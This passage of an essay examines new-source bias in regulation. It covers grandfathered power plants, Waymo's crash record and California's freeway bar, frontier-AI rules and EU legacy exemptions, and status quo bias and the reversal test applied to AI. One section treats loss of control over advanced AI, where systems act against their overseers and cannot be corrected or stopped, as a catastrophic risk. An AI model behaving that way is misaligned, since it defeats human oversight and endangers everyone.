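Exemptions do not always keep old equipment in use. Levinson (1999), in *Grandfather regulations, new source bias, and state air toxics regulations*, studied commercial printing and paint manufacturing. Only some states exempted existing plants from their rules on toxic air pollutants. If the exemptions delayed replacement, plants in those states should have had older equipment. Heutel (2010), in *Plant Vintages, Grandfathering, and Environmental Policy*, reports that Levinson found no significant difference in equipment age.

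This comparison could have detected a large effect on the age of equipment, but it cannot rule out a small one. States that grant exemptions may also differ from other states in ways that affect how often companies replace equipment. One possible reason for the different result is the cost of pollution controls, which can account for a fifth or more of the capital cost of a coal plant with a scrubber. If controls added much less to the price of a new printing works, its owner would have had little reason to keep the old one.

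Bushnell and Wolfram describe a study of the power industry from 1969 to 1983, in which Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue found that stricter rules for new plants had raised the average age of equipment but that the extra age had no significant effect on total emissions.

### Strict rules for new plants and exemptions for old ones

People often confuse two lessons from this research. Strict rules for new sources can raise total harm when they keep dirtier old sources in use, but the fault may lie in exempting the old sources rather than in regulating the new ones. Someone who draws only the first lesson might relax the rule for new plants instead of extending it to old ones, as the second lesson suggests.

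Garth Heutel's study helps separate the two. He built a model in which a boiler's owner decides each year whether to keep it, replace it, add a scrubber or buy cleaner coal. He fitted the model to data on about 1,800 boilers a year from 1985 to 1995. At the start, 87 per cent of them were exempt from the standards for new plants that followed the 1970 Act. He then simulated three changes to the law in 1985.

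| Change in 1985 | Boilers replaced at first | Emissions in 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| End the exemption | About 350 more | 60 per cent lower |
| Relax standards for new boilers by 10 per cent | About 50 more | 4 per cent higher |
| Tighten standards for new boilers by 10 per cent | About 40 fewer | 10 per cent lower |

Tighter standards for new boilers did delay replacement, as critics of such rules predict, but total emissions still fell. Heutel attributes the fall to fuel, because the additional boilers that owners built under the relaxed standards burned coal, which releases far more sulphur dioxide than oil or gas. Ending the exemption had a much larger effect because it changed the law for most of the country's boilers.

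These results come from simulations that depend on Heutel's assumptions about how owners maximise profits. He also could not tell why some boilers were exempt and others of the same age were not. But the main result does not depend on letting owners switch fuels. When he required owners replacing coal boilers to stay with coal, ending the exemption still cut emissions by about 55 per cent, mostly because owners installed more scrubbers.

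The first lesson does hold in some cases. Heutel cites an early study of cars, which found that stricter emission standards for new cars caused a short-term rise in pollution because people kept their old ones. Whether this happens depends on how many replacements the rule prevents. For the plants in the earlier example, suppose a share *k* of owners who would have replaced their plants now keep them. Requiring scrubbers only on new plants raises total emissions if

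*k* × 20,000 + (1 − *k*) × 1,500 > 15,000

which is true when *k* is above about 73 per cent. If the rule put off only half of them, average emissions would fall from 15,000 tons to 10,750. A critic of a rule that exempts existing AI models would likewise need evidence about how many people would keep using them and how harmful they are.

### Revesz and Lienke's case against exempting old plants

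Richard Revesz and Jack Lienke, two environmental lawyers, argue for the second lesson in *The Tragic Flaw of the Clean Air Act*, published in The Regulatory Review. They say the Act greatly improved air quality but would have done more, and sooner, if it had covered old plants properly. Revesz also co-wrote the 2025 study, so the argument and the best evidence for it come partly from the same person.

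Revesz and Lienke consider three defences of the exemption. The first is fairness, because owners built their plants relying on the law as it stood. They reply that investors know laws can change, and that society does not compensate them when demand falls or technology changes. There is some evidence that power companies anticipated regulation. Kizielewicz (2021), in *New study looks at effects of Clean Air Act on power plants*, describes research showing that the Clean Air Acts caused large, lasting falls in output and productivity at plants that opened before 1963 but had little effect on later ones. After Congress passed the first Clean Air Act that year, companies chose different designs and locations for their plants. The losses at the oldest plants also show that exemption from the federal standards for new plants did not protect them from every cost of regulation.

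A better defence of the exemptions is efficiency, since controls often cost more in old plants. Revesz and Lienke accept that this may justify an exemption for a while. But the savings from exempting an old plant shrink as it wears out and pollution controls become cheaper, so efficiency cannot justify an exemption without an end date.

The political defence of the exemption is that Congress could not have passed the Clean Air Act of 1970 without it, which fits Huber's view that legislators find it easier to exclude new hazards than to clean up old ones. Revesz and Lienke respond that the Clean Water Act of 1972 set federal standards for existing polluters as well as new ones. They add that owners of exempt plants kept lobbying to protect their advantage, so the exemption only postponed the opposition. But the later law does not prove that Congress would have passed a stricter Clean Air Act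 in 1970. If the only alternative was no Act at all, accepting the exemption may have been the better choice. Comparisons between exempt and regulated boilers cannot settle this because both operated under the law that Congress actually passed.

People with very different views of regulation oppose the exemption. *New Source Review*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, blames Congress for giving owners a valuable right to pollute at 1970 levels. The economist Robert Stavins argued in The Environmental Forum (2005) that a strong supporter of environmental protection can also want to abolish rules that depend on a plant's age.

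Revesz and Lienke do not think Congress should have imposed the full standard on old plants at once. They suggest following the Clean Water Act, which gave existing polluters five years to meet a fairly lax standard and six more to meet one almost as strict as the standard for new sources. Alternatively, each power plant could have kept its exemption until it was 30 years old. Once the exemption ended, the owner in the earlier example would compare $72 million a year for the old plant with $65 million for a new one, and would replace the old plant. An age limit would also remove the incentive to put off repairs, because leaving a plant unimproved would not extend its exemption.

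In 1990 Congress found another way to reduce the cost for existing plants. It required power companies to hold a tradable permit for every ton of sulphur dioxide they emitted, first from the largest boilers and later from nearly all of them, whatever their age. Existing plants received free permits based on how much fuel they had burned between 1985 and 1987. Owners kept receiving these permits even after closing a plant, so they did not have to keep it running to benefit.

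## Checking whether AI is judged more strictly than the risks it might replace

A new power station mostly takes over the work of an old one, but AI replaces existing hazards in some uses and adds to them in others. Anyone assessing a charge of new-source bias therefore has to check it one hazard at a time.

### Substitution and addition

A new hazard is a substitute if people who avoid it would face an older hazard instead, and an addition if they would otherwise face neither. A strict rule against a substitute can leave people worse off by sending them back to the older danger, as Huber argued about sweeteners. With an addition, there is no older danger to return to, but a strict rule may still take away benefits that outweigh the harm it prevents.

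| AI hazard | What would happen without the AI | Type |
|---|---|---|
| A driverless car injures somebody | A person would drive most of the same trips | Mainly a substitute |
| A chatbot gives bad medical advice | Some users would see a doctor, and others would search the web or do nothing | Depends on the user |
| A criminal uses AI to break into computer networks | The criminal would attack fewer networks by hand | Mainly an addition |
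| Developers lose control of an advanced AI system | Nobody would face this danger from older technology | An addition |

### Driverless cars and human drivers

Driverless cars are the clearest substitute, and most of the evidence on them comes from Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Waymo says its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against an estimated 3.77 for people driving in the same areas. Waymo made the comparison itself, using crash reports it must file with the federal government.

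Total harm falls only if enough of those miles replace human driving. If a share *s* of them does, there are fewer injury crashes when

*s* × 3.77 > 0.67

which is true when *s* is above about 18 per cent. Suppose 60 per cent of 100 million robotaxi miles replace human driving. People would have had about 226 injury crashes over those 60 million miles, and the robotaxis have 67 over the full 100 million, so there are about 159 fewer. Miles that a robotaxi drives empty between passengers replace nothing, and neither do trips by people who would have stayed at home.

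Some robotaxi passengers would otherwise have taken a bus or train. Fitzgerald (2026), writing for Streetsblog USA, considers human drivers too low a standard and cites an estimate that drivers die at ten times the rate of transit riders. A robotaxi could therefore be more dangerous than the bus it replaces, even if it is much safer than an ordinary car.

Waymo's comparison has several limits. About 32 per cent of injury crashes involving human drivers are never reported to the police, so Waymo raised the human rate to account for them. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74 per cent. The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars. However, Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles in which its cars had 90 per cent fewer injury claims than recent models with human drivers. Waymo has not driven far enough to compare deaths, because the national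 average is a little over one death per 100 million miles, and human drivers would have had only about three over the same distance.

An independent study supports the general result. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. The researchers excluded duplicate reports and trivial scrapes, then judged which remaining crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. That left 64 crashes, a rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers. The rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower, very close to Waymo's own figure.

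The result varied by city, from 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small. It covers only Waymo's driverless cars, because no other company disclosed how many miles its cars had driven.

### California's freeway bar

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Six days earlier, three of the cars had driven into an active construction closure near Burlingame. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. It then also stopped driverless freeway rides in its other markets.

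Waymo had already suspended freeway rides in May after similar incidents and started bringing them back in late July. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the DMV acted because the cars kept entering construction zones despite the company's corrections.

The DMV barred the cars from freeways, where nobody has shown them to be safer than human drivers, and let them stay on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week. Waymo's figure of 82 per cent fewer injury crashes covers surface streets only, because the company has driven too few freeway miles for a comparison. The decision is therefore not an obvious case of new-source bias, even though it left human drivers on the freeways.

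To show bias, a critic would need to know how often Waymo's cars and human drivers enter closed work zones per million freeway miles, and how much harm follows. The comparison should also account for the fact that a fault in Waymo's software could affect every car in the fleet, whereas a careless driver endangers only the people around one car. That is a good reason to restrict the whole fleet. The restriction also causes harm if passengers go back to human drivers who are more dangerous on freeways, but nobody can say how much without freeway data.

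California uses a stricter procedure for driverless cars than for human drivers. Under the rules announced in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test first with a safety driver and then without one, covering 50,000 miles at each stage for ordinary cars. It must also prepare a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the vehicle is safe. A human driver only has to pass a written test and a short road test. Waymo also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission to charge fares, and the commission approved one of Waymo's requests more than six months after the company filed it (CPUC, 2026).

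The DMV screens companies, but they can pass the screening. The April rules also let the DMV restrict where, how fast and in what weather a company's cars may drive, so it can respond to a problem on freeways without closing the whole service.

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that human drivers are a reasonable starting point but that robotaxis have to be "magnitudes safer" to expand. A car with 82 per cent fewer injury crashes is between five and six times safer. Requiring it to be ten or a hundred times safer before it could replace more human driving would be a clear case of new-source bias, unless the extra strictness prevented some other harm.

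### RAND's estimate of the cost of waiting

In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation estimated how many deaths such a standard might cause. Their report, *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*, compares two of their 500 scenarios. In one, Americans can buy driverless cars from 2020, when the cars are 10 per cent safer than the average driver, and the cars become about 90 per cent safer by 2035. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators wait until 2040 for cars that are nearly perfect, and the cars save 580,000 lives by 2070. Waiting therefore leads to about 520,000 more deaths. Early introduction saved more lives in the long run in all 500 scenarios.

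These are projections from a model, and events have not followed the first scenario, since nobody could buy a driverless car in 2020. The model also assumes that cars improve much faster once many people use them. Waymo reached its present safety record with 271 million miles, less than 0.01 per cent of what Americans drive in a year, which suggests that developers can make cars far safer before mass adoption. But Waymo did this on selected streets in a few cities, so this does not refute the model.

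Kalra thought the right standard for releasing the cars probably lay between slightly better than people and nearly perfect. She warned that a public backlash after one crash could stop the whole industry, which is a possible defence of Reimer's higher bar. RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse had co-founded a driverless-vehicle company and said this had not influenced the work.

The argument for releasing self-driving cars early assumes that engineers can learn from a crash that kills several people and correct the software, and that human driving is dangerous enough to justify the risk. Neither assumption clearly holds for the most serious danger that campaigners for a halt to AI describe.

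### Loss of control over advanced AI

Loss of control means that AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them and nobody can correct or stop them. If society declines to build such systems, it does not fall back on an older, worse source of the same danger, so Huber's argument about substitutes gives no reason to accept this risk.

A weaker charge of inconsistency remains. Suppose a government refuses to spend $1 billion to lower the chance of a catastrophic pandemic by a tenth of a percentage point, but makes AI companies bear $50 billion in costs for the same reduction in catastrophic risk from AI. Shifting some of the effort to pandemics would reduce the total risk further. But the disparity might equally be a reason to do more about pandemics without doing less about AI. And living with an old risk does not justify taking on a new one of the same size, because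 two separate 1 per cent risks make a total risk of nearly 2 per cent.

AI systems can also substitute for one another. If regulators block a model with good safeguards and its users switch to one with poor safeguards, the block may increase the danger. This possibility is a reason to compare the two models, but it does not show that society should have either.

Supporters of continued scaling can reply that advanced AI would displace old hazards of a different kind. It might help scientists to develop vaccines faster, for instance, and so make a pandemic less likely to kill on a large scale. If so, AI would add one catastrophic risk while reducing others, and the total could fall. In symbols, it falls if

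*f* × *B* > *A*

where *B* is the chance of catastrophe from other causes over some period, *f* is the share of it that continued scaling would remove, and *A* is the chance of catastrophe that continued scaling would add. Suppose *B* is 4 per cent and *f* is a quarter, so that scaling removes 1 percentage point. If *A* is 0.5 per cent, the total risk falls. If *A* is 3 per cent, it rises by 2 points.

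For this to count as substitution, its supporters would have to show more than a possible benefit. They should subtract any increase that AI causes in the same hazards, since a system that helps design vaccines may also help someone design a pathogen. They should exclude whatever existing models or specialised tools could achieve during a halt. If those would provide 0.8 of the 1 percentage point, continued scaling adds only 0.2. The protection also has to arrive in time, because a vaccine system ready in 2040 cannot offset a disaster in 2032. Finally, anyone who adds the risks together has to decide whether a pandemic that kills 100 million people is comparable to an event that leaves no survivors.

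These conditions do not rule the argument out. Someone who thinks loss of control is very unlikely and other catastrophes are fairly likely could meet them with a modest *f*. The disagreement is then about estimates, and calling the other side biased against new hazards does not help settle it.

### Rules before release: AI, drugs, aircraft and reactors

The charge of bias also depends on governments treating frontier AI strictly. In late 2026 they mostly did not, as a comparison with other new technologies shows.

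| New product | What the company must do first | Must it wait for official approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Drug (US) | Run clinical trials and submit evidence of safety and effectiveness | Yes, from the Food and Drug Administration |
| Aircraft design (US) | Show by tests and analysis that the design meets airworthiness standards | Yes, from the Federal Aviation Administration |
| Nuclear reactor (US) | Submit a detailed safety analysis of the design and site | Yes, from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, before construction as well as operation |
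| Frontier model (California) | Publish a safety framework and a report on the model | No |
| Frontier model (EU) | Assess and reduce serious risks and notify the European Commission | No |

The difference begins well before release. A drug company needs clearance to test a new drug on people, and a power company needs a permit to start building a reactor. An AI developer needs no comparable permission to train a model, even though some of the accidents people fear could happen during training or internal use.

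The main legal duties on AI developers in the United States come from California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, disclose their risk assessments when they release a new model, and report serious incidents. A company may release a model even if officials find its assessments unconvincing.

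The EU goes further. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, developers of general-purpose models, which include the models behind chatbots, have had transparency and copyright duties since August 2025. Developers of the most advanced models must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks and protect them from theft. The Commission can investigate and impose fines, but companies do not need its approval before releasing a model.

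The EU's AI Act comes closer to screening for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that sort job applicants or assess students. Makers must have these systems checked against the Act's requirements before sale, though in many cases they may do the checking themselves. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amendment has postponed them to 2 December 2027, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety laws. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026.

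Frontier models therefore face lighter rules than new drugs, aircraft or reactors. Driverless cars face stricter rules than frontier models, although their danger is far easier to measure. How strictly the law treats an AI system seems to depend more on which industry it enters than on how much harm it could do.

A halt to AI development that ended for any developer who proved its system safe would resemble drug licensing, but an indefinite halt would be stricter than all three licensing regimes, because a company could not end it by producing evidence. Even a conditional halt might work as a ban, because there is no agreed test for whether people can keep control of a much more capable AI system, whereas drug companies know what kind of trial will satisfy the regulator.

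### Exemptions for AI already on the EU market

European legislators also gave existing AI systems easier terms than new ones. Under Article 111 of the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, while developers of later models had to comply from the start. Makers of systems that generate images, sound or text got less time. If their systems were on the market before 2 August 2026, they had until 2 December 2026 to mark the output as artificial.

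Older high-risk systems have a more generous exemption. According to activeMind.legal's *Article 111*, which has the text from before the 2026 amendment, the Act applies to them only if their designs change significantly after the starting date. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless, but the others have no final deadline.

Postponing the rules therefore also exempted more systems. Under the original dates, a company that first sold a hiring system in January 2027 would have had to meet the requirements. Now that sale would come before the rules begin, and the system would stay exempt unless the company significantly redesigned it.

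Like the exemption for old boilers, this one ends when the owner makes a significant change, so it could discourage a company from improving an old system, even to make it fairer or more accurate. The effect may be weaker for software because a hiring system that never changes will soon lose customers. The two-year period for general-purpose models is closer to what Revesz and Lienke recommended for power stations because it has an end date. Few people are likely to be using models from before August 2025 by August 2027, so this period may matter little in practice.

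### Judging a model by what rivals have released

AI companies have written a comparison with substitutes into their safety rules, usually called frameworks, which describe the safeguards a model needs once it reaches certain dangerous abilities. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the danger had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic included a similar clause in its October 2024 policy, on the ground that its own model would then add little to the risk. Meta based the thresholds in its 2025 framework on whether a model would enable an attack that people could not otherwise carry out.

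This reasoning can be sound for a single decision. If anyone can download a rival's model that gives dangerous instructions, withholding a similar one may protect nobody. The comparison is weaker if the rival's model is expensive, restricted or likely to be withdrawn, because the new release would then give more people access to such instructions.

The rule causes difficulty when many companies apply it one after another. Suppose each will release a model up to 10 per cent more dangerous than the most dangerous one on the market. After ten releases the most dangerous model could be 2.6 times as dangerous as at the start, and after twenty 6.7 times, even though every company has kept to its rule and added only a small risk. The baseline rises because it includes the earlier results of the same race, much as the Park Service's "no action" plan for Yosemite included parts of the plan under review.

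A stricter rule, that no model may be more dangerous than its rivals, could also let the accepted level of danger rise over time, because safety tests are imperfect. If a test understates a model's danger, the company releases the model, and rivals are then allowed to match its true level of danger. These errors accumulate because overestimates don't offset them, since the company holds back any model that a test rates as too dangerous.

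Fixing the baseline outside the race would prevent this. California's law partly does so. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes dangers from information that the public can already get in similar form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model, such as a library book. Information available only from a competitor's chatbot does not qualify for this exclusion. Companies could also keep comparing themselves with rivals when making individual decisions, but set a fixed limit on the total increase in risk since a stated date.

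### Whether frontier AI has become an old source

Huber thought legislators spare old hazards because owners and customers fight regulation. Frontier AI may now have some of the same protection. This is an inference from AI's circumstances, and confirming it would take a study of how legislators decide.

The owners have already committed trillions of dollars, and a strict rule could leave some of their data centres idle. They also have organised defenders. In 2025 technology investors and a co-founder of OpenAI helped start Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots and would notice if they disappeared, unlike Huber's patients, who never learn which drugs they have missed. The EU has already given existing AI systems the kind of exemptions that old sources usually receive.

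The comparison fails in other respects. A coal boiler can run for half a century, but developers replace their best models within months and the chips within several years. The next frontier model is also a new source in the sense that matters most for safety, because nobody has experience of what it can do, and the track record of today's models is weak evidence about a model with abilities they lack. The industry can therefore have the political strength of an old source even though its newest products are as uncertain as a new source.

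That combination could lead to lenient rules for both. It could also lead established companies to support strict rules for new models, as long as their existing ones stayed exempt. A halt on training that let them keep selling their existing models would protect them from newcomers, just as the rules for new boilers protected the owners of old ones.

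## Testing a preference for the status quo by reversing it

AI companies may defend the present state of AI because they profit from it. Other people may prefer it simply because it exists, which is status quo bias if nothing else justifies the preference. Psychologists and economists have looked for this bias in many experiments, and two philosophers have proposed a way to distinguish it from a well-founded preference.

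### Experiments on the existing state

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave hypothetical decisions to 486 students at Boston University and Harvard. In one, the student inherits a large sum from a great-uncle and chooses whether to invest it in a moderate-risk company, a high-risk company, treasury bills or municipal bonds. Some students read a neutral version. Others read that the great-uncle had already invested much of the money in one of the four, and that the taxes and fees for changing the investment were insignificant.

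When the money was already in municipal bonds, 47 per cent of students chose them, compared with 32 per cent in the neutral version and 21 per cent when the money was in something else. Students also chose each of the other three investments more often when it was the existing choice than when another investment was, but chance could easily explain those differences. Only 19 students saw the version with the money in bonds, so this one question is weak evidence. All the questions together give stronger evidence. From them, Samuelson and Zeckhauser estimated that labelling one of two equally popular options as the status quo raises its share from 50 to 59 per cent, and that labelling one of four raises its share from 25 to 38.5 per cent.

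In another question, students divided scarce water between a town and nearby farms. Some read that the last commissioner had given the town 100,000 acre-feet in an earlier drought, and others read 200,000 or 300,000. On average, the three groups gave the town 153,000, 183,000 and 200,000. Students moved far from the old figure when it seemed wrong, but it still affected their answers.

Real customers show a similar pattern. Hartman, Doane and Woo (1991), in *Consumer Rationality and the Status Quo*, studied how households value a reliable electricity supply. They surveyed two groups of Californians, one with a much more reliable service than the other, and asked each to choose among six combinations of reliability and price. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1991), in *Anomalies*, give the results:

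| | Chose their own service | Chose the other group's service |
|---|---|---|
| Customers with reliable power | 60.2 per cent | 5.7 per cent, though it cost 30 per cent less |
| Customers with unreliable power | 58.3 per cent | 5.8 per cent, at a price 30 per cent higher |

The two groups differed little in income or in how much electricity they used.

New Jersey and Pennsylvania accidentally ran a larger experiment with car insurance. New Jersey drivers got a cheap policy with a limited right to sue unless they paid more for the full right. Pennsylvania drivers got the full right unless they gave it up for a lower price. *Revisiting the status quo bias* (Xiao, Piara and colleagues, 2021) reports that 20 per cent of New Jersey drivers bought the full right, while 75 per cent of Pennsylvania drivers kept it.

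Xiao and colleagues also repeated four of the 1988 questions with two groups of just over 300 Americans, after publishing their plans. They found clear support for the bias in three: a safety budget, the investments and a choice between college jobs. For the investments, the effect of labelling an option the status quo ranged from 0.16 to 0.47 on the Cohen's *h* scale, where 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium. If a quarter of people choose an option when something else is the status quo, effects of that size mean that 32 to 47 per cent choose it when it is the status quo. The differences for the two company investments were not statistically significant.

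In the fourth question, about the colour of a new car, the label made little difference. People could change the colour just by telling the dealer, whereas those offered a new job might reasonably have considered the cost of moving house. Xiao and colleagues suggest that such unstated costs could help explain why the bias was stronger in some questions than in others.

### Harm from acting and harm from doing nothing

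Keeping things as they are usually means doing nothing, so a preference for the status quo may be a preference for inaction. In *Reference points and omission bias*, Baron and Ritov (1994) describe an earlier experiment of theirs in which people imagined that a flu epidemic had a 10 in 10,000 chance of killing their child. A vaccine would prevent the flu but could itself kill. Most people would accept the vaccine only if its risk was well below 9 in 10,000, and the average limit among these reluctant people was about 5. Someone with that limit would refuse a vaccine that killed 6 children in 10,000, although 4 more in 10,000 would die without it. The reluctant participants became much more willing to accept the vaccine when they learned that the children it killed were the same ones the flu would have killed.

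Ritov and Baron (1992), in *Status-quo and omission biases*, separated inaction from the status quo by writing scenarios in which things would change unless somebody acted. People still preferred inaction. The 1994 experiments also found some attachment to the status quo itself, so both tendencies seem to exist.

Later research supports the preference for inaction but leaves its size uncertain. FORRT's *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists a successful replication, with 313 people, of a study in which participants judged harmful acts more harshly than harmful omissions. The smallest reported effect was 0.45 of a standard deviation. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022), a pooled analysis of 21 samples, estimated the effect at 0.45, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77. The effect was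 stronger for blame than for decisions, and there were some signs that studies with weak results had gone unpublished.

With AI, which course counts as doing nothing depends on the person. Scaling continues unless a government acts, so an official who prefers inaction will tend to let it continue. A company has to act to train a model, so the same preference would lead its managers towards a halt. The public may blame a developer more for deaths its AI causes than for deaths from diseases its AI might have cured.

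### Which findings show error

The electricity survey is weak evidence that preferring the status quo is an error. Customers with frequent power cuts may have learned to live with them, and Kahneman and colleagues accept that this could explain some of the result. Experiments in which people refuse to swap a gift they have just received for another of similar value are also weak evidence, because people may have grown fond of the gift, which is not an error.

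The investment question is better evidence because its wording ruled out switching costs, although a student might have assumed that the great-uncle had chosen wisely. Real differences between the two insurance policies also can't easily explain the insurance figures, unless drivers in the two states wanted very different things. Switching costs cannot explain the vaccine answers. Whether those answers are mistaken depends on ethics, because some people believe that killing a child is worse than letting one die. But a parent who only wants the child to survive makes a mistake by refusing the safer option.

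Changing course on AI would have drawbacks, so someone who prefers the status quo may have good reasons. Experiments on bonds and vaccines cannot show whether that person is biased.

### The reversal test

*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) proposed a test for such cases and applied it to a dispute over whether a medically safe way of raising human intelligence would do good overall. Critics feared, for example, that more intelligent people would be more easily bored or would invent worse weapons. Yet few of them would have wanted people to become less intelligent.

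The test has four steps:

1. Take a quantity that could be higher or lower, and find somebody who thinks that changing it in one direction would make things worse overall.
2. Ask whether changing it in the opposite direction would also make things worse.
3. If the answer is yes, ask why the present value is better than the values on either side of it.
4. If the person has no good reason, suspect status quo bias.

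Someone who rejects a change in both directions is claiming that the present value is a local optimum, better than anything nearby. Most values are not local optima, just as a walker in hilly country is rarely on a summit and can usually go uphill by stepping one way or the other.

People can pass the test by preferring a change in the other direction. The philosopher Michael Sandel objects to giving parents genetic control over their children, and he also seems to think that parents already have too much influence. By contrast, the US President's Council on Bioethics worried in a report on medical technology about the effects of much longer lives and said it would not want shorter ones, but it did not explain why the present lifespan would be better than either.

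Bostrom and Ord also discuss reasons for keeping the current value, one of which is adaptation. Evolution has probably matched the size of the human heart to the body, so a larger or smaller heart would be worse. But this reason fails if conditions have changed. For example, a taste for sugar helped people survive when food was scarce but harms them now that food is plentiful.

Transition costs are another reason to keep the status quo. The United States might be right to keep its old units of measurement, even though the metric system is better, because switching would be so expensive. But Bostrom and Ord point out that a transition is paid for once, while its benefits may be permanent.

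The third reason is risk. A society may suspect that a better position exists and still stay where it is, because a step in the wrong direction could be disastrous. Bostrom and Ord reply that a change can also turn out better than expected, so uncertainty favours staying put only if the expected losses exceed the expected gains. Those gains should include any reduction in existing dangers.

They admit that the test is less decisive for very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely than a narrow one to contain an optimum.

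### The double reversal test

Transition costs and risks are hard to weigh, and status quo bias can also affect how people weigh them. Bostrom and Ord therefore devised a second test, which they explain with a story. A chemical that nobody can remove gets into the water supply and will slightly damage everyone's brain. Scientists have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence just enough to offset the damage. Most people would want to use it.

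Years later the chemical is about to disappear. If people do nothing, they will end up more intelligent than they were before the accident. Hardly anyone would poison the water to prevent this. But the result is the same as if people had used the therapy when there had been no accident. So someone who would use the therapy after an accident, and would not later undo its effect, has a strong reason to favour it even without one.

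The story separates two meanings of "status quo": the existing level of intelligence, and the default, which is whatever happens if nobody intervenes. People act to keep the existing level when the chemical arrives, then keep to the default and let the level change when it disappears. Somebody who approves of both choices cannot be attached to the existing level for its own sake. The answers also reflect transition costs and risk, which people consider when they decide whether to undo the therapy.

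Neither test always favours change. Suppose a treatment could make everyone four inches taller. People might use it to keep average height from falling, then stop once the cause of the fall was gone. That would be consistent, because buildings, vehicles and clothes fit people of the present height, and being taller has no obvious benefit to offset the cost of replacing them.

### Clarke's objections and what is left of the test

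In *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, Clarke (2016) argues that Bostrom and Ord's description of the reversal test needs changing and that they do not make clear what burden of proof it imposes. He also thinks that they overlook a way to meet that burden and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they suppose.

The burden of proof needs care because people can hold a sound opinion without being able to defend it. A native speaker, for example, often knows that a sentence is wrong but cannot state the rule. Failing to explain a preference is therefore only weak evidence of bias, and weaker still if the questioner has thought about the subject for years and the other person has not.

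The test suits quantities that are by-products of other decisions better than quantities that somebody has been adjusting to get good results. A householder who wants the room neither hotter nor colder, for example, is not biased, because she set the thermostat herself. The comparison with a walker in the hills assumes that the walker has not been heading for a summit.

The test also detects only one kind of bias. Someone who wants more of every new technology will always pass, however poor their reasons. But the test still shows what a defender of the present value is claiming, and failing it is a reason to ask for evidence of that claim before calling anyone biased.

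### Reversing the pace of AI progress

Applied to the pace of AI progress, the reversal test challenges people who think both a faster and a slower pace would be worse. In the October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, these were the roughly one-quarter of Americans who thought the pace was about right. Those who thought it was too fast or too slow pass the test.

Adaptation is a poor defence of the present pace of AI development. The pace depends mainly on how much investors spend and how many chips factories can make, and nobody adjusts it to suit the public. The pace has also changed, as sales of AI computing power grew faster in 2023 than they do now. Someone who thought the pace was about right then and thinks the same today may simply approve of whatever pace there is.

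Transition costs are a better defence of the current pace. A sudden slowdown would leave companies paying for data centres they could not fill, and a sudden acceleration could require more electricity and more safety testers than are available. But these problems arise mostly when the change is sudden, so they give little reason to oppose a gradual change over several years.

The best defence of the present pace of AI development is that speeding up and slowing down both carry risks. A faster pace would leave less time for safety research, while a slower one might let less careful developers catch up with the leaders. Some pace in between would then be best, but defenders of the present pace still have to show that the best pace is close to it, rather than half or twice as fast.

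### Reversing the level of capability

If the quantity is the level of capability, people who would freeze AI at today's level but not return to the 2023 level have to explain why today's level is preferable. Dan Hendrycks's proposed pause on the largest training runs raises the same question. So does the history of the campaign, since the open letter of March 2023 asked for a pause at the level of GPT-4.

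Supporters of a freeze can explain why they would not return to the AI of 2023. Many people now rely on newer models in their work, and anyone who has downloaded one can keep a copy, so going back would mean taking tools away from people and searching for copies. A freeze would only stop developers from making something new. But these drawbacks of going back do not explain why AI should go no further.

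For that they need the argument from risk. Suppose today's AI is worth 100 on some scale of benefit, and a return to the 2023 level would be worth 90 after the cost of withdrawing newer models. The next level would be worth 120 if all went well and −1,000 if it ended in catastrophe. With a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, its expected value is

0.95 × 120 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 64

so today's level beats both alternatives. With a 1 per cent chance, the expected value is about 109, and the next level is better. The two are equal at about 1.8 per cent. A freeze can therefore pass the reversal test if the danger is large enough, and the dispute is then about the size of the danger.

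Critics can reply that the same calculation would have supported stopping in 2023, and that AI has improved greatly since then without a catastrophe. This is a fair point against anyone who predicted disaster by now. It is weaker against someone who put the chance at 5 per cent, because an event with that probability usually doesn't happen, and three years without a catastrophe are little evidence about systems with new abilities.

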